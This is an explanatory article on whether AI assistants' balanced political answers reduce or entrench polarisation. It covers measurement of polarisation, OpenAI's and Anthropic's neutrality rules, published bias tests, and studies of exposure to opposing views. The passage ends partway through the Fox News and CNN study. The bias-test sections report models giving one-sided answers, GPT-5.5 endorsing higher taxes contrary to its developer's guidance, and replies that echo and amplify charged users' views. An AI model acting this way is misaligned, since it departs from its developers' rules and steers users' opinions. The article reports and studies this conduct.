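# Does balanced presentation by AI assistants reduce political polarisation or entrench it?

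## What polarisation, entrenchment and balance mean, and how they are measured

Political polarisation is the division of a society into camps that disagree with each other, dislike each other, or both. AI assistants are chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that answer questions and write text. People ask them about politics, among other things, and the companies that make them instruct them to be even-handed on contested political questions. Most of the direct evidence on whether this brings readers closer together, drives them further apart or has little effect dates from 2025 and 2026.

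Suppose a woman who favours stricter gun laws asks an assistant whether they are a good idea, and it sets out the case for and against. She may decide that her opponents have a point and soften her view. Or she may accept the arguments she already agrees with, find fault with the others, and end up surer than before. An opponent of stricter laws could read the same answer and become surer of the opposite view, in which case the balanced answer would have moved the two further apart.

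Researchers have to decide what to count as polarisation and balance, because both words have several meanings. That choice can determine whether a study finds that balanced presentation reduces polarisation or entrenches it.

### Opinions

Issue polarisation is how far apart people's opinions on a policy question are. Researchers measure it by asking people to place themselves on a scale, say from 0 (gun laws should be much looser) to 10 (much stricter), and summarising the answers. One summary is the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the average answer. It is zero when everybody gives the same answer and grows as the answers spread out. The average alone does not measure this spread. Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman (2026), in *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries*, put 1.14 million survey respondents on common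 scales and found that Israel and South Korea have almost the same average position on social issues, but the standard deviation is 0.78 in Israel and 0.30 in South Korea.

Another summary statistic is the party gap, the absolute difference between the average answers of the two parties' supporters. It does not measure disagreement within each party.

Attitude extremity is the distance between a person's opinion and the midpoint of the scale. On a 0 to 10 scale, ratings of 2 and 8 both have an extremity of 3. Mean extremity is the average of these distances across everyone in a study. Entrenchment means that a person's existing view becomes more extreme or more certain.

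Studies that report "attitude polarisation" do not always measure distance from the midpoint of a scale. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 American adults talk with a chatbot that posed as a Democrat or a Republican, and asked for their opinions on a 0 to 100 scale before and after. They scored any move in the direction a person already leaned as polarisation and any move the other way as moderation. Someone who moved from 40 to 90 would therefore count as having moderated by 50 points, although their distance from the midpoint had grown from 10 to 40. Moves like that are presumably rare after four exchanges with a chatbot.

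Surveys need to ask about certainty separately, because the usual scales don't distinguish what people believe from how firmly they believe it. *Polarization and the Democratic System*, by Rostbøll, illustrates the difference with taxes. A person who goes from wanting lower taxes to wanting no taxes has changed what he believes, while a person who used to find low taxes somewhat attractive and now finds them non-negotiable has changed only how firmly he holds the belief. Similarly, a move from 7 to 9 on gun laws could mean that someone now wants a ban where she used to want background checks, or that she wants the same background checks more strongly. A person who stays at 8 but can no longer imagine changing her mind has become entrenched without moving on the scale.

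### Four people, one conversation

In a hypothetical example, two supporters of party A stand at 2 and 4 on the 0 to 10 gun scale, and two supporters of party B stand at 6 and 8. After each of the four talks to an assistant, the party A supporters stand at 1 and 5 and the party B supporters at 5 and 9.

| Measure | Before (2, 4, 6, 8) | After (1, 5, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 2.24 | 2.83 |
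| Party gap | 4 | 4 |
| Mean extremity | 2 | 2 |
| Average distance from own party's mean | 1 | 2 |

The average opinion is 5 both before and after the conversation. Before it, the distances from the average are 3, 1, 1 and 3. Their squares average 5, so the standard deviation is the square root of 5, or 2.24. Afterwards the distances are 4, 0, 0 and 4, their squares average 8, and the standard deviation is 2.83. In each party one supporter moved down a point and the other moved up a point, so party A's average stays at 3 and party B's at 7. The midpoint is also 5, so mean extremity is the average of the same distances without squaring, which is 2 both times.

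A researcher who reports the standard deviation will conclude that the conversation polarised these people, while one who reports the party gap or the mean extremity will conclude that it had no effect, and neither will have made a mistake.

By the measure in the last row of the table, polarisation has even fallen. Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Polarization*, list nine senses in which scholars use the word. In one of them, which they call group consensus, a population is more polarised the more united each camp is, and both parties in the example have become less united. For any two of the nine senses, one can construct a case in which polarisation rises in one sense but stays the same or falls in the other.

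Two people became more extreme and two moved to the middle. This is the main thing to know for a question about entrenchment, but it is visible only in each person's change, not in any of the four summaries.

Mean extremity can also mislead, because it can rise when people have moved no further apart. If the assistant had nudged all four people two points towards stricter laws, to 4, 6, 8 and 10, mean extremity would have risen from 2 to 2.5. The standard deviation and the party gap would not have changed, since everyone moved together. The rise would be evidence of a slanted assistant.

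These measures also diverge in real data. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) reports an experiment with six ordinary chatbots in which the standard deviation of opinions rose by about 0.1 on a 0 to 10 scale while the party gap hardly changed. The divergence is starker across countries, where knowing how polarised a country is on one measure helps very little in predicting the others. Ibrahim and colleagues compared the standard deviation with bimodality, which is whether opinions form two separate peaks, and alignment, which is whether people's positions on social issues predict their positions on economic ones. Countries with more spread were, if anything, slightly less likely to have two peaks (a rank correlation of -0.15, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match). The correlation was -0.08 between bimodality and alignment, and 0.28 between spread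 and alignment.

In their data, a person's social and economic positions are unrelated in the median country, but in the United States they correlate at 0.70, the highest figure among the 83 countries where the comparison was possible. An American who reads an argument about guns can probably guess the author's position on taxes, but in most of the world that guess would fail. This matters for interpreting the chatbot experiments because Kim's and Hewitt's teams both recruited Americans, and an answer that sets out "both sides" may work differently in most other countries.

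### Feelings

Affective polarisation is how much more warmly people feel towards their own political side than towards the other. The standard measure is the feeling thermometer, a survey question in which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), with 50 meaning no particular feeling. The score is a person's rating of their own party minus their rating of the other. In *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States*, Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues (2019) report that the average American score rose from 22.64 degrees in 1978 to 40.87 in 2016.

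That rise came almost entirely from people growing colder towards the other party. According to the University of Arizona's *Affective Polarization*, warmth towards one's own party was 70.7 in 1978 and 70.1 in 2024, while warmth towards the other party fell from 48.0 to 20.6. The exact level depends on how people take the survey. Good Authority's *Americans’ views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025) puts the 2024 rating of the other party at 26 when a live interviewer asks, and finds ratings 6 to 8 degrees lower when people fill in the form alone, presumably because they soften harsh opinions when speaking to a stranger.

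The same article warns against interpreting these numbers as hatred. The question is about warmth and favourability, and people who rate "the Republican Party" or "the Democratic Party" may be thinking of the party's leaders and activists rather than neighbours who support it.

People's feelings about the other side and their opinions on policy can change independently. Iyengar and colleagues argue that people can dislike the other side without holding extreme opinions, and that this dislike can grow even as the two sides move closer on policy. In the chatbot experiment by Kim and colleagues, affective polarisation fell in some conditions, but participants' own opinions on the issue did not measurably change. An assistant could therefore change how two people who disagree about guns feel about each other without changing how far apart their opinions are, and a study that measured only those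 opinions would not detect the effect.

### Four things called balance

"Balance" is just as slippery. Applied to the gun question, it can mean any of the following.

Even-handedness means answering requests from opposing political sides with the same quality, effort and respect. If one user asks for a letter urging a senator to tighten gun laws and another asks for one urging the senator to leave them unchanged, both get equally good letters. Each letter is entirely one-sided. Even-handedness is about how an assistant treats different users, and it doesn't require the assistant to show either of them the other side's arguments.

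A two-sided answer gives the case for and against in one reply. For example, if a user asks whether gun laws should be stricter, the assistant explains that supporters expect fewer deaths and that opponents want to protect self-defence and a constitutional right, without taking a side.

A weight-of-evidence answer presents the competing claims and how the evidence or expert opinion divides between them. For a question about guns, the assistant would separate the parts that research can address from those that depend on values. Researchers can study whether a waiting period reduces suicides, so the assistant would state whether their findings agree, conflict or are too few to tell. Research cannot settle how much freedom a given number of lives is worth, so the assistant can only lay out the positions on that part. When the evidence is lopsided, a two-sided answer that gives both claims equal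 standing creates false balance, which a weight-of-evidence answer avoids.

A counter-argument opposes the user's view, so a supporter of stricter laws gets the case against them. Some of the chatbots in the experiment by Kim and colleagues took the opposite position from the participant on an issue the participant had chosen. Someone who read only one such conversation would call it slanted. Any balance comes from adding the chatbot's arguments to what the user already believes, so the chatbot has to know the user's view to provide it.

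Readers would experience these four quite differently, so evidence about one does not automatically apply to another. Many experiments use chatbots that researchers told to persuade, agree or disagree. A default assistant, meaning a chatbot as released without such instructions, may do none of these consistently.

### Experiments

People who choose to discuss gun laws with a chatbot may already care more about politics or hold firmer views than people who don't. If they turn out to be more polarised, the chatbot need not be the cause. Researchers address this with randomised assignment, which lets chance decide who gets which conversation. With enough participants, the groups start out alike on average, so a later difference between them comes from the conversation or from chance. Statistical tests estimate how likely chance alone would be to produce a difference at least that large.

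One of these groups is usually a control group, which does not get the treatment under study. It is needed because people's answers drift between two surveys even if nothing happens in between, and thinking about an opinion for ten minutes can change it. Hewitt and colleagues therefore had their control group chat with the same models about travel. The standard deviation of opinions showed a clear rise when they compared before with after, but the rise was not statistically significant when they compared it with the travel group (p = 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold).

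The meaning of a result also depends on what the comparison group did. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, everyone discussed a political issue, and the baseline was a conversation with a chatbot from the participant's own party that agreed with the participant. Their finding that a disagreeing chatbot reduced polarisation means that polarisation was lower than after this baseline conversation. People who had no conversation might have ended up somewhere in between.

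Preregistration means that researchers publish their hypotheses, measures and planned analyses before they collect the data. It guards against choosing which result to emphasise after seeing the data, and the four-person example shows how easy that would be here. A team that measures the standard deviation, party gap, mean extremity and thermometer score has four chances to find a change, and can present whichever measure changed as its main result.

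### Less polarisation is not always better

Polarisation can fall because people come to believe something false, though much research treats a fall as an improvement. An assistant could convince all four people in the example of the same false statistic and so move them all to 5. Every opinion measure that rose or stayed the same in the table above would then drop to zero, but all four people would be worse informed.

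People can also converge on an injustice. Kreiss and McGregor (2023), in *A review and provocation*, argue that movements for equality often cause polarisation because dominant groups push back when their status is threatened. Their examples include the American civil rights movement and Black Lives Matter. They criticise researchers for measuring division without considering what it is about. By such measures, a country without conflict over segregation would have scored better on cohesion. They accept that polarisation becomes dangerous when it leads people to stop seeing their opponents as legitimate or to stop trusting the other side to hold fair elections.

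Rostbøll makes a related case from democratic theory. He argues that voters need parties that differ in order to have a choice, and that anger at opponents can be reasonable if they really are corrupt. He thinks democracy needs people to respect opponents as equals and be willing to compromise, and a person with radical opinions can do both. Neither the standard deviation nor the thermometer measures this respect or willingness to compromise.

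The thermometer score is a difference, so it can fall either because people feel warmer towards the other party or because they feel colder towards their own. When Kim and colleagues had people talk with a chatbot from their own party that disagreed with them, affective polarisation was 3.1 points lower than in the comparison group. About 2.3 of those points came from colder feelings towards their own party.

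## What AI companies' rules on political balance require and how far models comply

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for how their assistants should handle political questions. Under these rules, a user can get any of the four kinds of balance, depending mostly on how she words her request.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) is a public document in which the maker of ChatGPT describes how its models should behave. It forbids the assistant to steer users towards any agenda of its own. By OpenAI's definition, steering can include leaving out certain viewpoints, emphasising some over others, and refusing to discuss a controversial topic.

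OpenAI's rules treat factual and moral questions differently. On a factual question, such as whether the Earth is flat, the assistant should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should describe the relevant laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. OpenAI makes an exception for fundamental violations of human rights, so the assistant should say that slavery is wrong if asked whether it should be legal. It should also answer plainly when there is no valid opposing view, such as when asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports.

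Most political questions mix facts and values. For topics with several perspectives, OpenAI wants its models to present the strongest arguments for each and divide attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". Acceptance and evidence can conflict, and the rule doesn't rank them. If most people in a country believed that a waiting period for gun purchases reduced suicides, but good studies found no effect, the belief would deserve a lot of space based on acceptance and little based on evidence.

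The Model Spec includes the worked example "Should taxes be increased on the wealthy?" The answer OpenAI approves of has one paragraph on revenue for public services and fairness, another on lost investment, slower growth and tax havens, and closes by naming the trade-offs. This two-sided answer falls well short of a weight-of-evidence answer, although much of the dispute is about facts that economists study. It omits how much revenue past tax rises have raised, how much capital has left in response, and whether economists agree about either.

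Users can also ask for only one side. If someone wants an argument that cities should limit buildings to three storeys, the assistant should write it, without a lecture on the drawbacks. If someone writes "Taxes are bad. Change my mind," it should argue for taxes.

Objectivity is therefore a default that users can switch off. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that only an explicit instruction should switch it off, because the company does not want the assistant's objectivity to change with the mood of a conversation. It also promises never to use its hidden instructions to ChatGPT to compromise objectivity on purpose. Developers who build other products on OpenAI's models have more freedom. In one Model Spec example, a developer tells the assistant to oppose affirmative action, and the assistant does so when a user asks for its view. OpenAI concedes that this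 user may not know about the instruction.

### Anthropic's rules for Claude

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists the behaviour the company wants from its assistant. Claude should not volunteer political opinions. It should prefer neutral terms to loaded ones and represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. On request, it should make the best case for most viewpoints, well enough to pass the Ideological Turing Test, which means describing a view in a way that its holders would recognise and support.

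To get this behaviour, Anthropic uses a system prompt, which is a set of instructions the model receives before every conversation, and character training. In character training, Anthropic writes down traits in the first person and rewards the model for answers that fit them. Most of the published traits concern fairness and restraint, but one bears directly on entrenchment. Under that trait, Claude should present objective data without suggesting that users need to change their minds, because "it's not my place to push humans to challenge their perspectives".

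A model that followed this trait would never offer an unrequested counter-argument. Yet in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, a chatbot that disagreed with participants reduced polarisation compared with one that agreed. Anthropic has reasons for its restraint, since an assistant that argued with every user about politics would exert a great deal of influence that nobody asked for. But the restraint may also deprive some users of an argument that would have benefited them.

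Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a much longer statement of the character the company wants Claude to have, supports both sides of this question. Claude should be wary of promoting its own views, since it talks to so many people that small nudges could add up. It should also point out things people might not want to hear, and Anthropic considers it dishonest to give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy. These instructions would be hard to apply to a user who says that everyone on the other side is a fool.

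Like OpenAI, Anthropic does not impose its political standards on businesses that build products with its model. They can configure Claude to reflect their own values, as long as they follow Anthropic's usage policy.

### Other companies and the US government

Google similarly designed its assistant, Gemini, to give balanced responses that favour no political ideology, according to a company spokesperson quoted in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026). Elon Musk has promoted Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI, as "truth-seeking" and anti-"woke". This aim differs from balance, because someone confident of having found the truth has little reason to present the other side.

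In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into the models' answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write the principles into their contracts.

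The order covers what agencies buy, so it puts pressure on the assistants the public uses without directly regulating them. It also doesn't specify which kind of balance a supplier should provide, so a model could comply by giving two-sided answers, giving weight-of-evidence answers, or declining to take sides.

### What the rules are for

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises that its assistant will reduce polarisation. OpenAI justifies its rules on balance by appealing to users' autonomy, arguing that forming opinions is part of being a person and that an assistant should help people without shaping them. Anthropic wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair and trustworthy, and argues that a model that favours some views fails to respect users' independence.

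Anthropic comes closest to stating an aim for society. One of the traits it describes for Claude is avoiding rhetoric that could "sow division", and in its constitution it hopes that AI will help people debate productively and resolve disagreements. But it also warns there against a "homogenization of views", so it could not treat every fall in the spread of opinions as a success. Anthropic seems to want better reasoning, which might move opinions closer together or further apart.

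The companies' tests for political balance score the text their models write and don't measure whether reading it changes people's opinions.

### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic published its test in November 2025. It works in three steps:

1. Researchers write two requests on the same topic from opposing political positions, for example one about healthcare from a Democratic point of view and one from a Republican point of view. The full set has 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics. Some ask for persuasive essays, others for an evaluation of evidence, an opinion, a story or a joke.
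2. The model under test answers each request separately, so it cannot see that the other one exists.
3. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, grades the answers. For even-handedness, it checks whether both received similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would earn a low score. It also records whether each answer acknowledges opposing perspectives, and whether the model refused.

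| Model | Even-handedness | Answers that acknowledge opposing views |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | at most 31% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | at most 31% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% |

Anthropic first reported the second figure for Sonnet 4.5 as 28% and corrected it eleven days later. Refusals were rare. Meta's Llama 4 refused most often, at 9%.

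The two columns are only loosely related. Gemini scored highest on even-handedness but near the bottom on acknowledging the other side. Llama 4 was by far the least even-handed, but mentioned opposing views about as often as Grok. Even Claude Opus 4.1 left them out of more than half its answers, though the grader counted a caveat or an "although" as a mention. Leaving them out isn't necessarily a fault, since many of the requests were for one side's case and a long section of objections would weaken a persuasive essay.

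The ranking deserves some caution. Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without one, and it found that system prompts can change even-handedness appreciably. GPT-5's score of 89% may therefore not reflect how even-handed it was in ChatGPT. Anthropic also used its own model as the grader. When GPT-5 graded a sample, it agreed with Anthropic's model on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with the 85% agreement Anthropic observed between human graders in a similar exercise. This makes crude favouritism unlikely, though two models trained on much the same text could still miss the same biases. The test also covers mainly US politics and only single replies to short requests.

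### Equal essays, unequal readers

An assistant can score perfectly on even-handedness and either reduce or increase polarisation. Suppose that supporters of stricter gun laws average 7 on the 0 to 10 scale and opponents average 3. Each person asks an assistant for a persuasive essay for their own side, and the assistant writes equally good essays for both. If each essay moves its reader one point in the direction it argues, the averages become 8 and 2, and the gap grows from 4 to 6.

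Suppose instead that supporters read the case against stricter laws and opponents read the case for them. If everyone again moves one point toward the view in their essay, the groups end up at 6 and 4, and the gap shrinks to 2. The grader would give the same score both times, because it would be grading the same two essays.

Only the tester reads both essays, so a test has to measure separately whether a single answer contains both sides. Anthropic measures this, but treats even-handedness as the main result.

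How much this matters depends on who asks for what. People who want a letter to their senator presumably want it to argue for their own side, while a student preparing for a debate may need arguments for the other side. People who ask for a persuasive letter have usually made up their minds already, and reading it may influence them little. But an assistant's writing comparable essays for both sides does not prevent them from becoming more certain.

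### OpenAI's five political angles

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) comes closer to testing for entrenchment, because it checks whether a question's slant carries over into the answer. OpenAI wrote five questions on each of 100 topics from US party platforms and cultural disputes, ranging from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. The neutral question on immigration is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. In the charged liberal version, the country is funding "racist border militarization" while children die, and in the charged conservative version, it is being invaded.

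GPT-5 thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, then graded each reply for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- escalating it, by echoing and amplifying the user's stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist
- refusing without good reason

OpenAI's evaluation produces a score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. OpenAI wants the reasoning, coverage and facts to stay the same whichever way the question leans, though the tone may vary. A model that gave liberals and conservatives different answers of equal quality could score well on Anthropic's main measure but would fail OpenAI's evaluation.

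This test has a large exemption for one-sided coverage that the user asked for, so the persuasive essays in the example above would pass it too.

OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Replies stayed close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted questions. OpenAI found moderate bias on charged questions, and charged liberal questions shifted the answers more than charged conservative ones. The most common faults were personal opinions, one-sided coverage and escalation. Angry users are therefore the most likely to get an answer that feeds their anger, and their entrenchment would be the most worrying.

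OpenAI also applied its grader to real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The rate among political responses could be much higher, because the total includes recipes, computer code and holiday plans. If one response in a hundred were political, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 1% of political responses were biased, and if one in a thousand were political, 10% would be. OpenAI attributes the low figure partly to how rarely people ask politically slanted questions.

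### The Washington Post's test

In June 2026 Schaul, a *Washington Post* reporter, put 30 political questions to six models and sorted each reply by hand as containing a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The questions came from researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford, who had used them to study whether Americans perceive a slant in chatbots' answers.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of its answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 24 of its 30 answers (80%) and only right-leaning arguments in one. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments in 70% of its answers, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Grok 4.3 in 40%. Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab advertises as built on conservative principles, did so in 50%.

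These results are compatible with the high even-handedness scores from Anthropic's test, even leaving aside the difference in model age. A model can write equally good essays for both sides on request and still lean one way when a user asks an open question.

In one of its answers, GPT-5.5 endorsed higher taxes on the wealthy. The question was almost word for word one that OpenAI uses in the Model Spec to illustrate a balanced answer, so on this point the model did the opposite of what the guidance describes. OpenAI told the *Post* that it could not replicate the findings.

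However, the *Post* instructed every model to use no more than 30 words, to write at the level of a ninth-grader (a pupil of about 14), and to give "the essay" no title. A rerun published on the forum LessWrong, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, got similar results with the same instructions, then removed them one after another. The table gives the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments.

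| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The *Post*'s published result | 80% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No instructions at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No instructions, fringe questions left out | 15.8% | 0% |

Under the last set of conditions, GPT-5.5 presented both sides 81.1% of the time. Although the instructions contained nothing about politics, they accounted for more than half of its one-sided answers. The word "essay" may have contributed, since essays usually argue for something, but the differences between individual instructions were within the margin of error.

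Gemini fitted both sides into nearly every answer under the same 30-word limit, so the limit alone does not explain GPT-5.5's one-sided answers. GPT-5.5 seems to drop the opposing case when space is short, and users sometimes ask for short answers.

The last row of the table reflects a change in the questions, not in how the models answered. The rerun kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one, which removed 11 of the 30. One discarded question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. The *Post* had counted a yes as the right-leaning answer, though most Republicans would presumably say no.

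Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for conquest, which contributed to its 93%. Whether that deserves credit depends on the rule applied, because a count of left and right arguments does not distinguish biased omissions from justified ones. OpenAI tells its models to avoid false neutrality where no valid opposing view exists, and a war of conquest for resources is plausibly such a case. The Decoder objects more broadly that on some of the topics the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus or universal human rights, and that a model supplying it for balance would treat that consensus and those rights as matters of opinion.

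An answer can present both sides and still favour one. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* also reports a stricter scoring of the 19 remaining questions, in which two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, judged whether the answers favoured one side. They found at least some preference for the left in 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers, but only 21.1% failed to give right-leaning arguments substantive consideration. About half of its answers therefore considered those arguments properly but still favoured the left to some degree. Claude Opus 4.8 leaned left in 29.5% of its answers and gave right-leaning arguments substantive consideration in all of them.

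A lean of this kind breaks OpenAI's rule against taking a stance when the question is about values, such as the death penalty. On an empirical question, such as whether tariffs do economic harm, the evidence may support the lean. In that case, the answer reflects the weight of evidence, even if a conservative reader dislikes its conclusion.

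## What happens when people are exposed to the other side

Researchers use the term "cross-cutting exposure" for contact with people, news or arguments from the other political side. How it affects people is an older question than what AI assistants should write, and researchers have studied it using everyday conversations, Twitter accounts, Facebook pages and cable television.

### Who people talk to

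*The persistence of cross-cutting discussion in a politicized public sphere* (Mutz, 2025) compares two surveys of Americans' political conversations, conducted just before the 1996 and 2020 presidential elections. In both, a random sample of people named up to three others they discussed politics with and said how much they agreed with each. Mutz scored each respondent's circle from -3 (overwhelmingly like-minded) to +3 (overwhelmingly opposed).

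In both years, people who met more disagreement were more tolerant, meaning more willing to uphold the civil liberties of political groups they disliked. The number of good reasons they could give for the other side's views was also closer to the number they could give for their own. But they were less likely to vote.

Between the surveys, the average number of people named rose from 1.66 to 2.01, and the share of Americans who named nobody fell from 24% to 13%. Nearly all the growth came from like-minded people, and the number of opponents named barely changed. Yet tolerance fell by about 9%, and the gap more than doubled between the number of reasons people could give for their own side and the number they could give for the other side.

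This is hard to reconcile with the idea that hearing opponents makes people tolerant, because Americans had as many opponents to talk to as before. When Mutz split the score into its parts, she found that the number of opponents was only weakly related to a person's tolerance. The number of like-minded people was more strongly related, and people with more of them were less tolerant. She now thinks that the balance between the two matters and that her earlier emphasis on opponents was misplaced.

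Surveys like these can show that people with politically mixed social circles tend to be more tolerant, but not whether the mixing causes the tolerance or the reverse. As Mutz points out, intolerant people may prefer the company of people who agree with them. Tolerance is also different from warmth, since someone can defend a group's right to march and still detest the group.

The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) describes an experiment by Hobolt and colleagues in which people in the UK discussed immigration policy over Zoom, in either like-minded or mixed groups. Opinions became more extreme and affective polarisation rose after the like-minded discussions, while affective polarisation fell after the mixed ones. Discussion among like-minded people therefore seems to cause polarisation as well as result from it, at least in the short term.

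### Paying Twitter users to follow the other side

Social media posts can't answer questions or notice when they have given offence, as a conversation partner can, and their effects may be less benign. Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, asked Democrats and Republicans who visited Twitter at least three times a week to rate ten policy statements on a seven-point scale. A week later the researchers offered a random group $11 to follow a bot (an automated account) for a month, without telling them what it would post. Every day it reposted 24 messages from politicians, opinion leaders, media organisations and non-profits on the other side. Participants could earn up to another $18 from weekly quizzes that checked whether they were paying attention.

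Among the 542 Republicans, those who received the offer ended up 0.12 points more conservative than those who did not (p = 0.008), a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation. Among the 697 Democrats, those who received it ended up 0.02 points more liberal, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.45).

The evidence that Republicans react worse than Democrats to opposing views is weaker than it looks from the two p-values, although that result is often taken to mean they do. The published figures imply that the two reactions differed by about 0.10 points with a standard error of about 0.05, which is borderline significant by the usual standard.

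It is also unclear who read the messages. Of the 316 Republicans who received the offer, 181 followed the bot for the whole month, and only 53 answered every quiz question correctly. The quizzes tested whether people remembered some of the content, but couldn't show which messages they had read or how carefully.

Bail and colleagues report larger effects for Republicans who complied more: 0.19 points for those who followed the bot, 0.31 for those who got some quiz questions right and 0.60 for those who got all of them right. This increase mostly reflects the method, so it is not good evidence that closer reading produced a stronger reaction. The method attributes the whole average effect of the offer, 0.12 points, to one group of compliers, on the assumption that the offer changed nobody else. The smaller the group, the larger the resulting figure. For the 121 Republicans who got some questions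 right, 0.12 × 316 ÷ 121 gives 0.31, the published number. These figures therefore can't show whether careful readers or irritated skimmers moved the most, though the 0.12 average holds in either case.

The researchers also could not tell why the Republicans' views shifted. The bot added both more politics and more opposing views to people's feeds, and either could have contributed. It also reposted political elites, who are more polarised than ordinary voters, so Republicans may have found these messages more off-putting than those of ordinary liberals.

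### Changing what Facebook shows

Levy (2020), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, tested a gentler intervention that was closer to ordinary life. In early 2018, Levy recruited American Facebook users and randomly assigned them to be offered subscriptions to four liberal news outlets (such as MSNBC and *The New York Times*), four conservative ones (such as Fox News and *The Wall Street Journal*), or none. Participants received no money for subscribing, and about half of those offered subscriptions accepted at least one. Of the 37,494 people who completed the opening survey, 17,635 completed another about two months later.

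The change to their feeds was small. Over the first two weeks, people offered opposing outlets saw 31 extra posts from those outlets, while a typical feed contained more than 2,300 posts in that period. People offered like-minded outlets saw 64 extra posts from them. Much of the difference came from Facebook's algorithm, which showed people fewer posts from opposing outlets even after they had subscribed.

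Political opinions did not measurably change. The estimated effect was 0.005 standard deviations, and the data rule out an effect larger than 0.8% of the difference between liberals and conservatives. There was no sign of a backfire effect, in which opposing arguments strengthen people's original views.

Feelings did change, but only slightly. On the feeling thermometer, affective polarisation was 0.58 degrees lower among people offered opposing outlets than among those offered like-minded ones. Levy estimates the effect at 0.96 degrees for people who actually subscribed, which is small compared with the average American's affective polarisation of about 41 degrees. The thermometer result on its own is not statistically significant at the usual threshold, but a broader index of five questions shows a clearer fall of 0.03 standard deviations.

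Most of this change came from warmer attitudes towards the other party, and the largest effect was on whether people found it difficult to see things from each party's point of view. Levy found little evidence that participants had learned new facts or come to see their opponents as less extreme. Levy favours the explanation that participants learned some of the other party's arguments but did not find them especially important, and so kept their opinions while understanding better why someone might disagree. If this is right, a two-sided answer could do some good without persuading anybody.

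Levy also estimated that a feed split equally between the two sides would shrink the thermometer gap by 3.94 degrees. This assumes that people would keep using Facebook as before, but Levy's data suggest that they use it a little less when it shows them more from the other side.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested showing people less of what they agree with, rather than adding opposing news. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, they cut content from like-minded friends, pages and groups by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users during the 2020 presidential election. These users saw more from the other side and less uncivil language, but none of eight preregistered measures of their attitudes, including affective polarisation and how extreme their ideology was, changed measurably.

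This result doesn't necessarily contradict Levy, whose effect was so small that even an experiment of this size could miss it. It is evidence against the idea that breaking up echo chambers would quickly reduce polarisation. But political information and news made up only a small fraction of what users saw from like-minded sources, so removing a third of the content from those sources left much of the political content they saw unchanged.

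A more recent experiment had more success. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) reports a test of five algorithms that rearranged or replaced posts in the feeds of 9,386 adult social media users, most of whom joined the study in August and September 2024. The algorithms had a statistically significant effect on three of ten outcomes, including polarisation. But only some of the algorithms focused on exposure to other views. One favoured posts that challenge political stereotypes, for instance, and another added news. The result is good evidence that the make-up of a feed can affect polarisation, but weaker evidence about the effect of opposing arguments in particular.

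### Paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN

The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested the largest dose of exposure to the other side. According to CJR's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022), they started with registered voters who watched the conservative channel Fox News regularly and CNN for less than half an hour a month. Their participants said they watched 14 hours of Fox a week, and 92% were Republicans.

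*When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (Lempinen, 2022) describes an experiment with 763 Fox News viewers. The researchers randomly chose about 40% of them and offered them $15 an hour to watch CNN instead of Fox on weekday evenings in September 2020, with weekly quizzes to check that they did. This group watched an average of 5.8 hours a week for four weeks.

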